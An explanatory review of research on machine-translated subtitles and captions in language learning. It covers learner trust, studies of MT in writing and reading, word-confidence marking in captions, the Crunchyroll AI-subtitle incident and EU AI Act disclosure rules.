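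Researchers could make questionnaires more informative by recording a viewing session first, then comparing the number of errors each learner encountered with the learner's own estimate. Asking about a film watched the night before, instead of "captions in general", would also reduce the influence of a few memorable mistakes.

### How overtrust and undertrust fit together

Judging machine translation in general is different from judging one subtitle. Learners may say that machine translation is unreliable and still believe a wrong subtitle such as "brother", because it fits the scene and they have no reason to think about machine translation while watching. They may also doubt a correct subtitle because its wording is unusual. If so, the same person can trust some subtitles too much and others too little during the same film.

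The evidence on what affects these decisions is strongest for proficiency. It comes from Xiao and colleagues' study of 452 visitors, although they read short messages instead of watching videos. The evidence for speed comes from 18 errors in one clip, and for context, it comes mainly from what a few viewers said about particular scenes. Qiu and Pym suggest that learners with little confidence in their own Chinese trust the subtitles more, but they base this largely on the learner who heard "Jinling".

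The effect of learners' expectations is harder to assess because none of these studies varied them at random. Researchers could show every learner the same subtitles, but tell a randomly chosen half that a translator wrote them and the other half that a machine did. Any difference in how the two groups judged the subtitles would then come from the label. The researchers would also have to count how often learners doubted correct subtitles, as well as how many errors they noticed. Suppose a video has 100 subtitles, 20 of them wrong, and three learners mark the ones they doubt.

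| Learner | Wrong subtitles doubted, out of 20 | Correct subtitles doubted, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 48 |
| C | 4 | 16 |

Learners A and B notice the same number of errors, but B doubts 60% of correct and wrong subtitles alike, so B's doubts don't help identify the wrong ones. C doubts 20% of both, and so believes 16 wrong subtitles and rejects 16 correct ones. A warning that made C doubt as many subtitles as B does would triple the number of errors C notices without making C any better at telling correct subtitles from wrong ones.

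## Experiments on machine translation in reading and writing

Learners usually write better texts with machine translation (MT) than without it, so research on MT in reading and writing looks more encouraging than research on faulty subtitles. However, better texts written with MT are not evidence that the learners' English has improved. Testing that requires another writing task later, without MT, and few researchers have set one.

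### Better essays and better English

*The effectiveness of machine translation in foreign language education* (Lee, 2023) reviews 87 studies published between 2000 and 2019, with a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) as a secondary method. Most of the studies reported benefits, particularly for writing. However, Google Translate improved greatly when it switched to neural networks in 2016, so much of this research concerns programs that learners no longer use.

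According to *Effects of machine translation on L2 writing proficiency* (Lee and Kang, 2024), most earlier studies looked only at what students wrote while they had machine translation (MT). An exception was Fredholm (2019), in which secondary school students used a more varied vocabulary with MT but lost this advantage without it.

Lee and Kang tested what 59 Korean pupils aged 14 retained after using MT to revise an essay. Their English was around elementary level (A2) or below. The pupils first had 20 minutes to write in English, without help, about a person they respected. About 45% could not do this and wrote mostly in Korean. Next, they wrote the essay in Korean, put it through Google Translate and used the translation to revise their first attempt. Their teacher corrected the remaining mistakes, and they had a week to study the corrected essay. They then wrote it again without MT,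 and once more two or four weeks later.

| Average | Before MT | With MT | A week later, without MT | Final essay, without MT | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 5 | 1.61 | 4.83 | 3.66 | 2.51 | 28% |
| Length in words | 43 | 124 | 103 | 73 | 37% |
| Number of different words | 18 | 73 | 60 | 47 | 52% |
| Errors, adjusted for length | 8.41 | 1.95 | 3.73 | 5.45 | 46% |

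The last column gives the improvement that remained in the final essay as a share of the improvement while the pupils had MT. For the overall score, it is (2.51 − 1.61) / (4.83 − 1.61), or 28%. Lee and Kang conclude that the pupils remembered about half of what they had learned from MT. That fits the figures for different words and errors, but not the figure for the overall score.

Even this may give MT too much credit. The pupils wrote about the same person every time, had a week to memorise a version their teacher had corrected, and had their Korean text in front of them for the final essay. They may have learned that one essay without learning how to write others, and only a new topic could show whether they could use what they had learned elsewhere. There was also no comparison group, and pupils who spent a week studying a model essay by their teacher might have done just as well.

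The essays suggest that simpler sentences are easier to retain than complicated ones. One pupil began with "My repect person is YJS", changed it to "The person I respect the most is YJS" with MT, and still had the correct sentence a week later. But by the final essay, she had lost most of the complicated sentences. She could not remember how to write "when they made mistakes" in English, so she wrote it in Korean.

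Lee and Kang think pupils retain words better than grammar because a translation shows which L2 word matches an L1 word, whereas a grammatical pattern runs through several words and isn't explained. Pupils who wrote the final essay after four weeks made about twice as many grammatical errors as those who wrote it after two (3.00 versus 1.47). The two groups were made up of different pupils, so some of the difference may have existed from the start.

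*The effects of machine translation (MT) use on the writing quality* (2026) examines how using MT influenced the later, unaided writing of 130 Korean university students learning English at three proficiency levels. Separating the levels is important because a translated model text may help a student who can barely write a sentence much more than one who can already write a page.

In a 12-week experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025), every group's English speaking improved slightly, but no group that practiced with AI tools, including one that used a chatbot translator, did significantly better than the control group. *Effectiveness of AI Translation Tools on EFL Translation Skills in Higher Education* (Man and Meganathan, 2026) describes this experiment in its review of 26 studies published between 2008 and 2025.

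### What learners do with a translation program

Jolley and Maimone (2025) recount in *Machine translation and language teaching and learning* that teachers and researchers have argued about machine translation programs since universities and schools first had access to them in the mid-1980s. In the early 2000s, free services such as Babel Fish and Google Translate led to worries about poor translations, cheating and students skipping the work of learning. People have since raised the same worries about chatbots.

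Learners use MT in several different ways. In Man and Meganathan's review, some used Google Translate as a dictionary. Others wrote what they could in English and translated only the parts that were too hard, or drafted a whole text in their L1 and translated all of it. Some translated their English back into their L1 to check that it meant what they intended.

Learners also tried to get better translations. Croatian students ran difficult sentences through both Google Translate and ChatGPT and compared the results. Adults in a Polish study wrote short, simple Polish sentences for the program to translate, then expanded the English. Vietnamese students who disliked a ChatGPT translation gave the model more context or clearer instructions. Many learners treated the output as a draft and edited it.

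Learners who look up single words get more practice than those who translate a whole draft, because they still have to choose the right sense and build the sentence. A program that translates the whole draft does both for them, although it has more context and may choose better words. Results from one kind of use may therefore not apply to another.

Much of the evidence on learners' habits is self-reported, which may make learners sound more careful than they are. Man and Meganathan judge the effect of AI tools on translation skills to be "moderately to strongly positive" when learners use them strategically. They base this judgment on an overall reading of varied studies and did not calculate an average effect. Many of the benefits they describe are improvements in work students did with the tools.

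### How a wrong translation gets into an essay

Suppose a Spanish speaker is writing in English about a bad week before an exam. The learner types *El sueño no me dejaba estudiar* into a translation program, meaning that they were too sleepy to study. *Sueño* can mean either "sleepiness" or "dream", and the rest of the sentence doesn't make clear which is meant. The program translates it as "The dream wouldn't let me study."

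The English is grammatical and sounds rather literary. A learner who doubts "dream" can look it up and will find *sueño*. Translating the sentence back into Spanish gives *El sueño no me dejaba estudiar*, exactly what the learner wrote. The error arose because *sueño* can mean either "dream" or "sleepiness", and back-translation fails to reveal it for the same reason. The learner hands in the essay and may remember the sentence as a good way to say they are tired.

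The easiest remedy is to change the Spanish. *Tenía tanto sueño que no podía estudiar* ("I was so sleepy that I couldn't study") is much less likely to be mistranslated, because *tener sueño* is the ordinary expression for being sleepy. Adding an earlier sentence about having slept for three hours would also help a program that uses context. A second program might reveal the problem by producing a different translation, but if both produced "dream", the error would seem even more reliable. All these remedies require the learner to suspect that the Spanish is ambiguous, which is difficult when they wrote it and know what it means.

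Real essays contain similar errors. Shin and Chon (2023), in *Second language learners’ post-editing strategies for machine translation errors*, asked 57 Korean university students to write an essay in Korean about the internet, translate it with Google Translate and correct the English. One translation said that people become immersed in the internet "without their knowledge", but the writer meant "without realizing". The translation suggests that somebody did something to these people in secret. Because each word is correct and the general idea of not knowing is there, a learner would need a good feel for English phrases to notice the error.

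Of the 931 translated sentences, 331 had at least one error, and 236 of the 360 errors were mistranslations. Shin and Chon traced 50 of these mistranslations, about one in five, to poorly written Korean. The program caused the rest, so writing clearly in the L1 helps but does not remove most of the risk.

The program also left out words. In a sentence about people wasting time, it wrote "scrolling the screen" but omitted the writer's word "meaninglessly". Like the missing adverbs in French translations, this omission is easy to overlook.

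### How many errors learners correct

All the students in Shin and Chon's experiment spoke Korean as their L1 and had written the original text, so they knew what the English was supposed to mean. They also had time set aside for editing. Although they were better placed to find errors than a film viewer is, they left 98 of the 331 faulty sentences (30%) unchanged.

| | Advanced learners (C1) | Upper-intermediate learners (B2) |
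|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences left unchanged | 23% | 36% |
| Accuracy of meaning before editing, out of 5 | 4.46 | 4.51 |
| Accuracy of meaning after editing, out of 5 | 4.60 | 4.53 |

Only the advanced learners' texts improved significantly. They were training to teach English in secondary schools, and the others to teach in primary schools, so the groups differed in more than proficiency. An unchanged sentence also does not show whether the student missed the error or noticed it but did not know how to fix it, and a teacher would need to respond differently in each case.

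Learners can introduce new errors when they edit machine translations. Google Translate produced "Some people also fall in love with shopping on the Internet", and an advanced learner changed this to "Some people also addicted with shopping on the Internet". The learner's version is closer to the intended meaning but has two grammatical mistakes that were not in the machine translation.

The students also edited 185 (31%) of the 600 sentences that the researchers considered acceptable, compared with 70% of the faulty ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Of all the sentences they edited, 44% had not needed changes. Some of these edits were matters of taste, such as replacing "waste our time" with "waste your time".

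Shin and Chon argue that the less advanced learners' edits lowered the quality of their texts, because sentences with certain kinds of edit had lower final scores. But learners edit bad sentences more often than good ones, and the analysis did not account for how good each sentence was before editing. The average score of these learners' sentences rose very slightly, so there is little sign that editing made their texts worse overall.

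Shin and Chon cite a 2018 study by Kol and colleagues in which more proficient students again did better. Intermediate students identified 54% of Google Translate's mistakes, and advanced students identified 73%. The advanced students corrected 87% of the mistakes they identified, or about 64% of the total (0.73 × 0.87). The task was designed to test awareness of mistakes, so students who are simply trying to finish an essay may find fewer.

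*Processing of Machine Translation Errors by Korean Learners of English* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 25 learners judged English translations of Korean sentences, using a task from Chung's 2024 experiment. Advanced learners distinguished right from wrong translations more clearly and were better at recognising errors in proverbs and in the subjects of sentences. Korean often leaves out the subject, so a translation program has to supply one in English and may choose the wrong one.

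Less advanced learners looked at these subject errors often and kept returning to them, but still had difficulty judging the translations. They may have sensed a problem they could not identify. If so, telling them to read more carefully would not help much. They would need to learn how English and Korean differ in their use of subjects, and then check who is doing what in each sentence.

### Whether training helps

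In a 2019 experiment by O'Neill, which Lee and Kang cite, students trained to use MT wrote better than those who used it without training and those who did not use it. This is the most direct evidence that teaching people to use MT improves what they write with it. The experiment does not show whether the training improves their unaided writing.

In a 2021 experiment that Shin and Chon cite, Cancino and Panes randomly assigned high school learners to use Google Translate with instruction, to use it without instruction, or to write without it. Both groups with access to Google Translate scored higher for accuracy and sentence complexity.

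Shin and Chon's students also had some training. Before writing, they learned about the history of MT and practised on sentences with typical errors between Korean and English. They still left 30% of the faulty sentences unchanged. The study had no untrained group, so the effect of the training is unknown, but a short introduction was clearly not enough.

Longer practice may work better. In *Recursive editing with Google Translate*, Chang, Chen and Lai had second-year university students edit repeatedly with the program for a semester, and examined their error correction and writing. According to Lee and Kang, the students' writing became more complex with machine translation but not longer.

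Lee and Kang recommend teaching students to write clearly in their L1, check the translation against other sources and translate it back into the L1. The *sueño* example shows why a course should also cover the limits of each check. Back-translation would miss that error, but it can reveal a missing adverb, because the adverb will be absent from the new L1 sentence.

### Reading with a translation

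Researchers have studied reading much less than writing. *Translation research and the space for translanguaging*, a review of 44 studies of translation in English teaching, lists 13 on writing and two on reading.

Chung (2023), in *L2 Learners’ Use of Raw Machine-Translated Output in Reading Comprehension*, gave 30 advanced Korean learners of English three English story extracts of about 500 words. One had no translation, one was followed by a Korean translation from the program Papago, and one was preceded by a Papago translation. Each translation had about eight to ten errors, mostly of meaning and none grammatical. The learners could skip the translation but could not return to either text when answering the questions.

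| | No translation | Translation after the English | Translation before the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the English | 193 seconds | 205 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Time on the translation | – | 64 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Correct answers on the main point | 63% | 73% | 83% |
| Correct answers requiring inference | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| Correct answers on details the program got wrong | 54% | 57% | 59% |

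The type of text made no significant difference to the answers. Learners with a translation did no worse than those without one, even on questions about mistranslated details. But each learner answered only three such questions per story, which gives 90 answers for each column. That is enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more, so the errors may have misled some readers without showing up in the results.

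More strikingly, learners who saw the translation first spent 43% less time on the English than learners with no translation. This may matter little to someone who only wants the story, but it gives a language learner much less practice. Chung recommends reading the English first, both for this reason and because learners who spent longer on the translation tended to score lower. That tendency was not statistically significant, and it might arise because weaker readers need the translation more and would score lower anyway.

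Another problem is that Chung varied which story appeared in each position, but not the order of the three conditions. Everybody began with a story without a translation and ended with one that followed its translation. By then, some may have been tired or eager to finish, which would also shorten their reading.

After the experiment, half the learners who had used the translations called them inaccurate, but about 80% said the translations had made the stories clearer. Both can be true because a translation can get several details wrong and still show who is speaking and what is happening. Chung cites two earlier experiments in which readers understood raw MT about as well as human translations, but those readers did not also have to read the original language.

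### Language models and older translators

The studies in Man and Meganathan's review moved from Google Translate to ChatGPT as chatbots became popular. In one of them, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) found that both novice and advanced student translators produced more fluent texts with ChatGPT than on their own. The advanced students preferred ChatGPT's translations but often checked them, knowing that its output could sound confident but be wrong. Kwok and colleagues (2025) found that student translations had more varied vocabulary after revision with GPT.

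Chen and Lin (2025), whom Man and Meganathan also cite, found that how language models compare with standard translation programs depends on the instructions and on how much cultural knowledge the text requires. The best language models had a clearer advantage in the 2025 translation competition, but professional annotators judged those translations, and the competition did not test whether learners could use them well.

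Learners can also ask a chatbot to explain its choices. A learner could ask whether "The dream wouldn't let me study" means that the writer was tired, and the chatbot might well detect the mistake. Lee and Kang's pupils had trouble remembering grammar that nobody had explained to them, so explanations could help where a translation alone does not. To test this, researchers would have to give one group only translations and another group translations with explanations, then ask both groups to write on a new topic without AI.

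The models in the 2025 studies are well behind those of late 2026, so the error counts will have changed. Fewer errors in total would not show whether learners now catch a larger or smaller share of them. As with captions, better translations could lead learners to check less and miss more of the errors that remain.

### Arguments over using MT in class

Supporters say MT lets beginners write about things that matter to them. Most of Lee and Kang's pupils could not write a paragraph in English, so they had previously taken fill-in-the-blank tests. With MT, they could describe somebody they admired. Lee and Kang expect this to build confidence but did not measure it.

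Anxiety may be one reason learners turn to MT. In *Machine Translation and L2 Anxiety Among L2 Learners*, Schoonmaker-Gates and Kupatadze investigated how the two are related. Even a strong relation could have more than one explanation, since anxious learners may rely on MT for comfort, and learners who rely on MT may become more anxious about writing without it.

MT can also help learners notice what they do not know. In *Machine translation as a form of feedback on L2 writing*, 23 Japanese university students described a picture in English and then in Japanese. They received both a teacher's corrections and a machine translation, in different orders, and described the picture again without the feedback. A student who writes "He is wearing the umbrella" and then sees "He is holding an umbrella" in the translation can notice that both the verb and the article differ.

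Machine translation (MT) rewrites the student's sentence instead of marking the mistake. If the student writes "The man walks his dog" and the program gives "A man is taking his dog for a walk", the student may conclude that "walks his dog" is wrong. Beginners are the least able to tell an error from an acceptable alternative. Lee and Kang therefore recommend that teachers discuss the differences with students, which reduces the time that MT saves but makes the comparison more useful.

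Critics worry most about dependence. Man and Meganathan report that some students in Dinh's 2025 study said ChatGPT made writing "too easy" and feared they were not practising their English. Chon and colleagues (2021) described students who could have written a decent paragraph themselves but translated one instead. People who never form their own sentences will probably not get better at it.

Fredholm's students went back to a less varied vocabulary without MT, but this does not prove that MT harmed their writing, because they might have written no better if they had never used it. To show harm, an experiment would need a comparison group that spent the same time writing without MT and ended up with better English. The result might favour MT for beginners who would otherwise have written almost nothing, but might not for students who could have written the paragraph alone.

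Developers can also design software that requires more work from learners. In *Promoting revision in L2 writing*, Park and Ryoo (2026) describe Writing Helper, a program they built because ordinary chatbots let learners produce whole texts with little effort. It gives separate feedback on grammar, style, structure and content, and learners have to reach a set standard as they revise. Park and Ryoo compared it with standard chatbots in a study of 45 Korean university students. A program like this makes it harder to skip the writing, although students can still open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

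Another objection is that MT makes vocabulary bland. Shin and Chon cite a study by Chung and Ahn in which learners used more varied but more common words with MT. This could hold back advanced students who need to write precisely, but it matters less for beginners, who have more use for "tired" than for "fatigued". Kwok and colleagues' results also suggest that language models may not have the same effect.

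MT is harder to defend when it hides errors. Chon and colleagues found more mistranslations and poor word choices in texts written with MT than in texts that learners wrote without help. This may be partly because learners writing alone avoid ideas they cannot express, while MT lets them attempt more and get more wrong. But a teacher can see and correct a learner's "I very tired", and may mistake a mistranslation such as "The dream wouldn't let me study" for a deliberate image. If a program makes every doctor a man, that may also look like the student's own choice. Unless the teacher asks for the L1 draft as well, neither of them may notice that the text doesn't say what the student meant.

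## How errors should be disclosed to learners

Learners and teachers often can't tell from a text that it contains an error, so whoever produced the text has to warn them. The producer can label captions as written by software, publish how often that software gets words wrong, and mark doubtful words in the captions, for example by underlining "cats" if the recogniser gave that word a low confidence score.

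These disclosures help with different decisions. Suppose a learner reads "the cats sleep here all winter" in the film about bats. A label gives the learner no more reason to doubt "cats" than "winter". An error rate of 5% means about one word in 20 is wrong, which helps in choosing a captioning tool but not in judging this line. Only a mark on "cats" could prompt the learner to replay the line.

### One recogniser, many error rates

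A published error rate can mislead learners if their videos differ from the recordings used to measure it. In a doctoral thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, Pucci tested a speech recogniser from the company Cedat85 on 15 recordings of political speeches, debates and lectures in English and Italian. About 10% of the words were wrong overall, but the rate was 2.4% for an L1 English speaker reading a speech fairly slowly and 18.7% for an English lecture in a hall with poor acoustics.

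Pucci later used the same company's recogniser to caption a university seminar in which the main speaker had a foreign accent and another person sat far from the microphone. The word error rate was about 33%. A company could truthfully advertise this recogniser as 90% accurate, but students at that seminar would see more than three times as many errors as they expected. An error rate is therefore useful only with a description of the speakers and the recording.

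### What a confidence score can reveal

Recognisers can give each word a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the word is to be right. Pucci checked whether these scores could warn learners about errors. Cedat85 had already designed a caption format that showed the scores in four bands.

| Confidence score | Appearance in captions | Words | Wrong words | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | White | 20,943 | 213 | 1% |
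| 90–99.9% | Grey | 7,247 | 634 | 9% |
| 70–89.9% | Red, underlined | 2,139 | 615 | 29% |
| Below 70% | Red, struck through | 2,294 | 1,137 | 50% |

Words with lower scores were more likely to be wrong. The correlation between a word's score and whether it was right was 0.52, which Pucci calls medium (1 would be a perfect match). But no cutoff score fully separated right words from wrong ones. Half the words in the lowest band were right, and some in the highest were wrong.

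A score is well calibrated if it matches how often words are right. Of all the words with a score of 80%, for example, 80% should be right. A correlation can't show this, because halving well-calibrated scores would make them far too low without changing the correlation. Even well-calibrated scores can be useless for finding errors. If 92% of a program's words were right and it gave every word a score of 92%, the scores would be well calibrated but wouldn't show which words were more likely to be wrong.

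Cedat85's recogniser was slightly overconfident. Its confidence scores averaged 94.9%, but only 92.0% of the scored words were right (30,024 of 32,623). Among words scored 70–89.9%, 71% were right, which is near the bottom of that range. Developers can lower scores that are generally too high, but a simple adjustment doesn't change how the words rank, so a wrong word that scored higher than most right words will still do so.

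### Errors that escape marking

A wrong word can get a high score if it fits both the sound and the sentence, as "cats" might on a windy recording. The 213 errors with a score of 100% come to about one in every 157 words, or roughly one a minute at ordinary speaking speed. Some of these weren't real mistakes, since the count included spelling differences, such as "neighborhood" where the human transcriber had written "neighbourhood". Pucci found 285 such false errors in the whole set, and they may account for many of the errors with full scores, because the recogniser had the right word.

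Words that the recogniser leaves out have no score. They made up 719 of the 3,318 errors, more than a fifth. If the recogniser drops "not" from "do not touch the bats", every word left on the screen could still have a score of 100%.

A developer therefore has to choose between missing errors and marking correct words. Pucci's counts can be used to calculate the results of three such choices.

| Words to mark | Share of caption words marked | Marked words that are wrong | Share of all errors marked |
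|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 70% | 7% | 50% | 34% |
| Scores below 90% | 14% | 40% | 53% |
| Scores below 100% | 36% | 20% | 72% |

At the strictest setting, the software would mark more than a third of the text and still miss 28% of the errors. Learners would also have to understand that an unmarked word could be wrong. Otherwise the marks might increase their trust in the errors the software missed.

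### Four caption formats

Before testing the marks, Pucci asked 42 Italian university students, most of them proficient in English, whether they would want the marks in live lecture captions. Ten said yes, 16 said no and 16 were unsure. Two-thirds expected the marks to distract them.

Pucci asked 18 students about marks that showed errors and the other 24 about marks that showed the recogniser's confidence. The answers were similar, but the difference matters in practice because software can't reliably mark its own errors, and a student who expects it to will misread both the marked and the unmarked words.

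Pucci then designed two simpler formats with three bands. Words with scores of 80% or more were unmarked, those from 50% to 79.9% were underlined, and those below 50% were struck through. One version showed the doubtful words in red, and the other had no colour because many students had worried about distraction.

Sixteen students, four for each format, watched an eight-minute seminar video about pidgin and creole languages and answered ten multiple-choice questions. The captions often showed "pigeon" instead of "pidgin" and "career" instead of "Creole".

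| Format | Average score out of 10 | Students who found it useful to see the recogniser's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain captions | 5.75 | Not applicable |
| Four bands, with grey and red | 6.25 | 4 of 4 |
| Three bands, with red | 7.25 | 3 of 4 |
| Three bands, no colour | 6.50 | 0 of 4 |

The differences in scores were not significant (p = 0.82). With groups of four, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 questions out of ten. The best format's lead over plain captions comes to six more correct answers among four students, so one or two strong students could explain it. (One sentence in the thesis gives the lowest score to the four-band format, but the table and the statistical model both give it to plain captions.)

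The students' opinions are more informative, although the groups are just as small. Seven of the eight who saw red marks thought it useful to know how confident the recogniser was. However, when asked whether the format had helped them understand the video, only one gave a clear yes, and another answered "more yes than no". One student said that the marks might have shown when to listen more closely if the captions had contained fewer errors.

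All four students who used the colourless format disliked it and found it distracting, even though Pucci had removed the colour to avoid distraction. One explained, "I intuitively interpret underlined words as relevant, rather than potential errors." Underlining normally adds emphasis, so a learner could easily mistake a doubtful word for one worth studying. The preferences students state before trying a format are evidently a poor guide to what will suit them.

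The marks may also have failed to prevent a serious misunderstanding. Pucci reports that the captions had "impossible" in place of "possible" and "language" in place of "un-language-like". On a question about the structure of pidgins, 13 of the 16 students chose one of two answers that matched these errors. At least nine of the 13 had marked captions, since only four students had plain ones. No group had correct captions, so the students may have chosen these answers because the question was difficult.

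### Marking the translation

In bilingual captions, a warning must also appear on the L1 line, where learners seem to get most of the meaning. But in a cascade, where one program transcribes the speech and another translates the transcript, the translation program may give *gatos* a high confidence score because it is a correct translation of "cats", even though "cats" is a recognition error. Developers could copy the recogniser's low score for "cats" to *gatos*, but matching words across languages is harder when the translation rephrases the sentence.

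Translation errors need a separate estimate. Quality estimation programs, which don't need a human reference translation, could rate each subtitle as soon as the software produces it, and some could also mark doubtful words.

Automatic ratings are least reliable for single lines, which are what viewers need to judge. A warning based on the LLM ratings in Almaghout and colleagues' study would also have led learners of Egyptian Arabic to believe that translations into the formal variety were fine. Researchers would need to test such warnings on subtitles with learners before anyone could recommend them.

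### What YouTube tells its users

YouTube's warning about caption errors is on a help page for video creators, not viewers. The page encourages creators to add professional captions first, but it doesn't give error rates for any language or accent. Viewers who open the subtitle menu can see that a track is "auto-generated", but not how accurate it is.

Viewers therefore depend on the creator to act on the warning. A creator who doesn't speak the language of the video well, or who has hundreds of videos, may never check the captions.

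YouTube replaces the automatic captions of a live stream after it ends, and the new captions may differ from the ones viewers saw. A learner who copied a sentence during the stream might not find it in the recording. An error count for the live captions also may not apply to the recorded version.

### Crunchyroll's subtitles

A company can accurately label the subtitles it shows only if it knows how they were made. In 2025, viewers of the anime streaming service Crunchyroll found the words "ChatGPT said" and nonsensical sentences in the subtitles of a new series, *Necronomico and the Cosmic Horror Show*. MultiLingual's *Crunchyroll Faces Backlash Over AI-Generated Subtitles Gone Wrong* reports that the company blamed an outside supplier for using AI without proper oversight and against company policy.

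Earlier that year, Crunchyroll's president, Rahul Purini, had assured fans that the company would use AI for tasks such as helping them find programmes, but not for translation or dubbing. Viewers therefore had good reason to think that people had written the subtitles. If Crunchyroll's account is right, the company didn't know this was false, although its supplier did. Crunchyroll said it was investigating and working to replace the subtitles.

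Viewers learned about the AI only because somebody had left two words of a chatbot's output in the file. If the supplier had deleted them, viewers might have blamed the remaining mistakes on a careless translator. They might not have noticed more fluent errors. Someone learning Japanese from the series could have copied a false translation into their flashcards.

A general promise about AI doesn't show how a supplier made a particular file. A streaming service could instead require a short record with each subtitle file, naming the software used and the person who checked the translation. The service would still have to compare some of the subtitles with the soundtrack, since a supplier willing to break the policy might also falsify the record.

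### What EU law requires

The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act exclude most captions and translations. Some of the rules cover providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and others cover deployers, who use the systems professionally. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July to explain how the rules work.

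| Rule | What it requires | How it affects captions and translations |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with AI | Covers chatbots but not automatic translation or transcription tools |
| Article 50(2) | Providers must add a mark that software can detect to AI-generated content | Does not cover AI translations of text or transcriptions of conversations |
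| Article 50(4) | Deployers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | May cover translated news that nobody has properly reviewed |

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a learner who asks a chatbot to translate a sentence should know that it is a chatbot, but the article doesn't require the same disclosure from a dedicated translation site. Because Article 50 covers the origin of content and not its accuracy, the chatbot's provider doesn't have to disclose how often its translations are wrong.

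The exception for translations rests on the assumption that they don't substantially change the meaning. That holds for a good translation, but not for a subtitle that tells viewers to touch the bats when the guide told them not to. The Commission says that whether a change is substantial must be assessed case by case, so there is some room for argument. Even if Article 50(2) did apply, it would require a mark that software can detect, not a warning on the screen.

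The closest example to video captions in the guidelines appears to be "transcriptions of conversations". The same reasoning should apply to accurate captions of a film's narration, even though narration isn't conversation. The guidelines also exclude "image captions", which are short descriptions of pictures. The law firm Stephenson Harwood shortens this to "captions" in its summary, which a reader could wrongly take to include video captions.

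Dubbing can fall under stricter rules than subtitles. The guidelines require a machine-readable mark when AI produces realistic speech in a specific person's voice. A mistranslated video might therefore need a mark if the AI dubbing imitates the speaker's voice, but not if the same error appears only in subtitles.

The rule on public information could matter to learners who study with the news. In one example from the guidelines, an AI-supported translation of an article needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. An unreviewed translation would probably need one, and a news organisation's unreviewed subtitles might too. The rule doesn't cover fiction. It also doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot produces for one user, which suggests that a translation made by one viewer's browser extension would be exempt as well.

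The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave existing generative systems extra time to comply with the marking rule. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the extension ended on 2 December 2026.

The exception for translations is less settled. According to an article on Conventus Law, a legal publishing platform, an earlier draft apparently covered single-purpose translation tools, so the Commission may have changed its position late. William Fry's *Part 1*, a commentary on the draft, points out that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

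### Caption rules in the United States and Britain

American and British rules on captions are older and have a different purpose. In 2014, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted four quality standards for television captions, which must be accurate, match the timing of the speech, run for the whole programme and not cover important parts of the picture. The FCC did not set a minimum accuracy score. American rules also cover television programmes that later appear online, but not videos that members of the public make for the internet.

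In Britain, Ofcom's code on television access services sets the share of programmes that broadcasters must subtitle. Both regulators wrote their rules mainly for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, who can't rely on the soundtrack and may have nothing to go on when a sentence is missing from the captions. Learners benefit from the same standards, but the standards don't address their particular risk of learning something false about a language from a line that seems to make sense.

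### What a course should disclose

A language course could give learners much more useful information than the law requires. Suppose a teacher prepares a course that uses English nature films to teach Spanish speakers 24 words. The figures are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems and date | Names and versions of the recogniser and translation program; captions produced on 2 November 2026 |
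| Language pair | English captions with a translation into the Spanish of Spain |
| Speakers tested | Narrator from London: 3% of words wrong. Two guides from Glasgow: 11% |
| Errors by severity | In 400 Spanish subtitles: 4 believable falsehoods, 10 confusing lines and 25 minor errors |
| Taught words | The 24 words occur 60 times. The teacher found and corrected 5 errors, including "goat" for "stoat" |
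| Human checking | A bilingual teacher checked every line with a taught word. Nobody checked the others |

The versions and the date matter because a newer system can be worse for some speakers, as the audits of English accents found. Separate results for the narrator and the guides prevent a good average from hiding poor captions for one accent. A learner moving to Buenos Aires can see from the language variety that the subtitles may not use *vos*.

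Counting errors by severity separates missing commas from false statements, which a single percentage can't do. Even a translation that passes under the NTR model may reverse an instruction. The 60 taught words, in their context, deserve the closest attention because learners will try to remember them.

When a teacher finds that a taught word is wrong, correcting the error is better than only disclosing it. If the teacher can't edit the captions, they could add a note beside the video explaining that the animal at 12:40 is a stoat (*armiño*), not a goat, so that learners have the right word as well as the warning.

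A small check leaves some uncertainty even if it finds nothing wrong. If a teacher checked 60 occurrences chosen at random from a much longer course and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. (With no errors in a sample of n, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n.) The course should report how many occurrences the teacher checked, not just the result.

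"Checked by a person" also needs a definition. For its rule on published text, the Commission doesn't count a spelling or grammar check as human review, and requires somebody with relevant knowledge to examine the substance. If AI makes substantive changes after that review, the exemption no longer applies. A language course could adopt both principles by calling captions checked only if a teacher has compared the Spanish with the English, not just read the Spanish for mistakes, and by repeating the check whenever new captions are generated.

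Few learners will read the whole table before every film. The course could put it on a separate page and show a short notice at the start of each video: "Software made these subtitles. Your teacher checked the lines with this week's words. Other lines may be wrong even if they sound natural." The notice should appear with the video because, under the Commission's guidelines, a notice isn't clear if people can easily miss it, for example because it is in the terms of use or under several layers of menus. A general statement that a website uses AI isn't specific enough either.

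### Cost, ignored warnings and needless distrust

The work required is a reasonable objection to the full table. If a teacher needs 30 seconds per line, checking 60 lines with taught words takes half an hour, while checking all 400 subtitles takes more than three hours. Grading errors by severity also requires training. The objection is stronger because corrected lecture captions didn't improve quiz scores in the trial, although the quizzes didn't test language learning.

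A teacher with little time could check only the words being taught and tell learners that the rest of the captions are unchecked. Companies that sell captions to many schools have less excuse for such limited checking, because they can spread the cost of one careful test over all their customers.

People may also stop noticing warnings. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and recommends fitting notices to the situation. For systems that interact with people, it considers one prominent notice enough in most cases, with reminders where the risks are higher. Similarly, a course might show the general notice once per video and add other warnings only to lines that a teacher knows are wrong.

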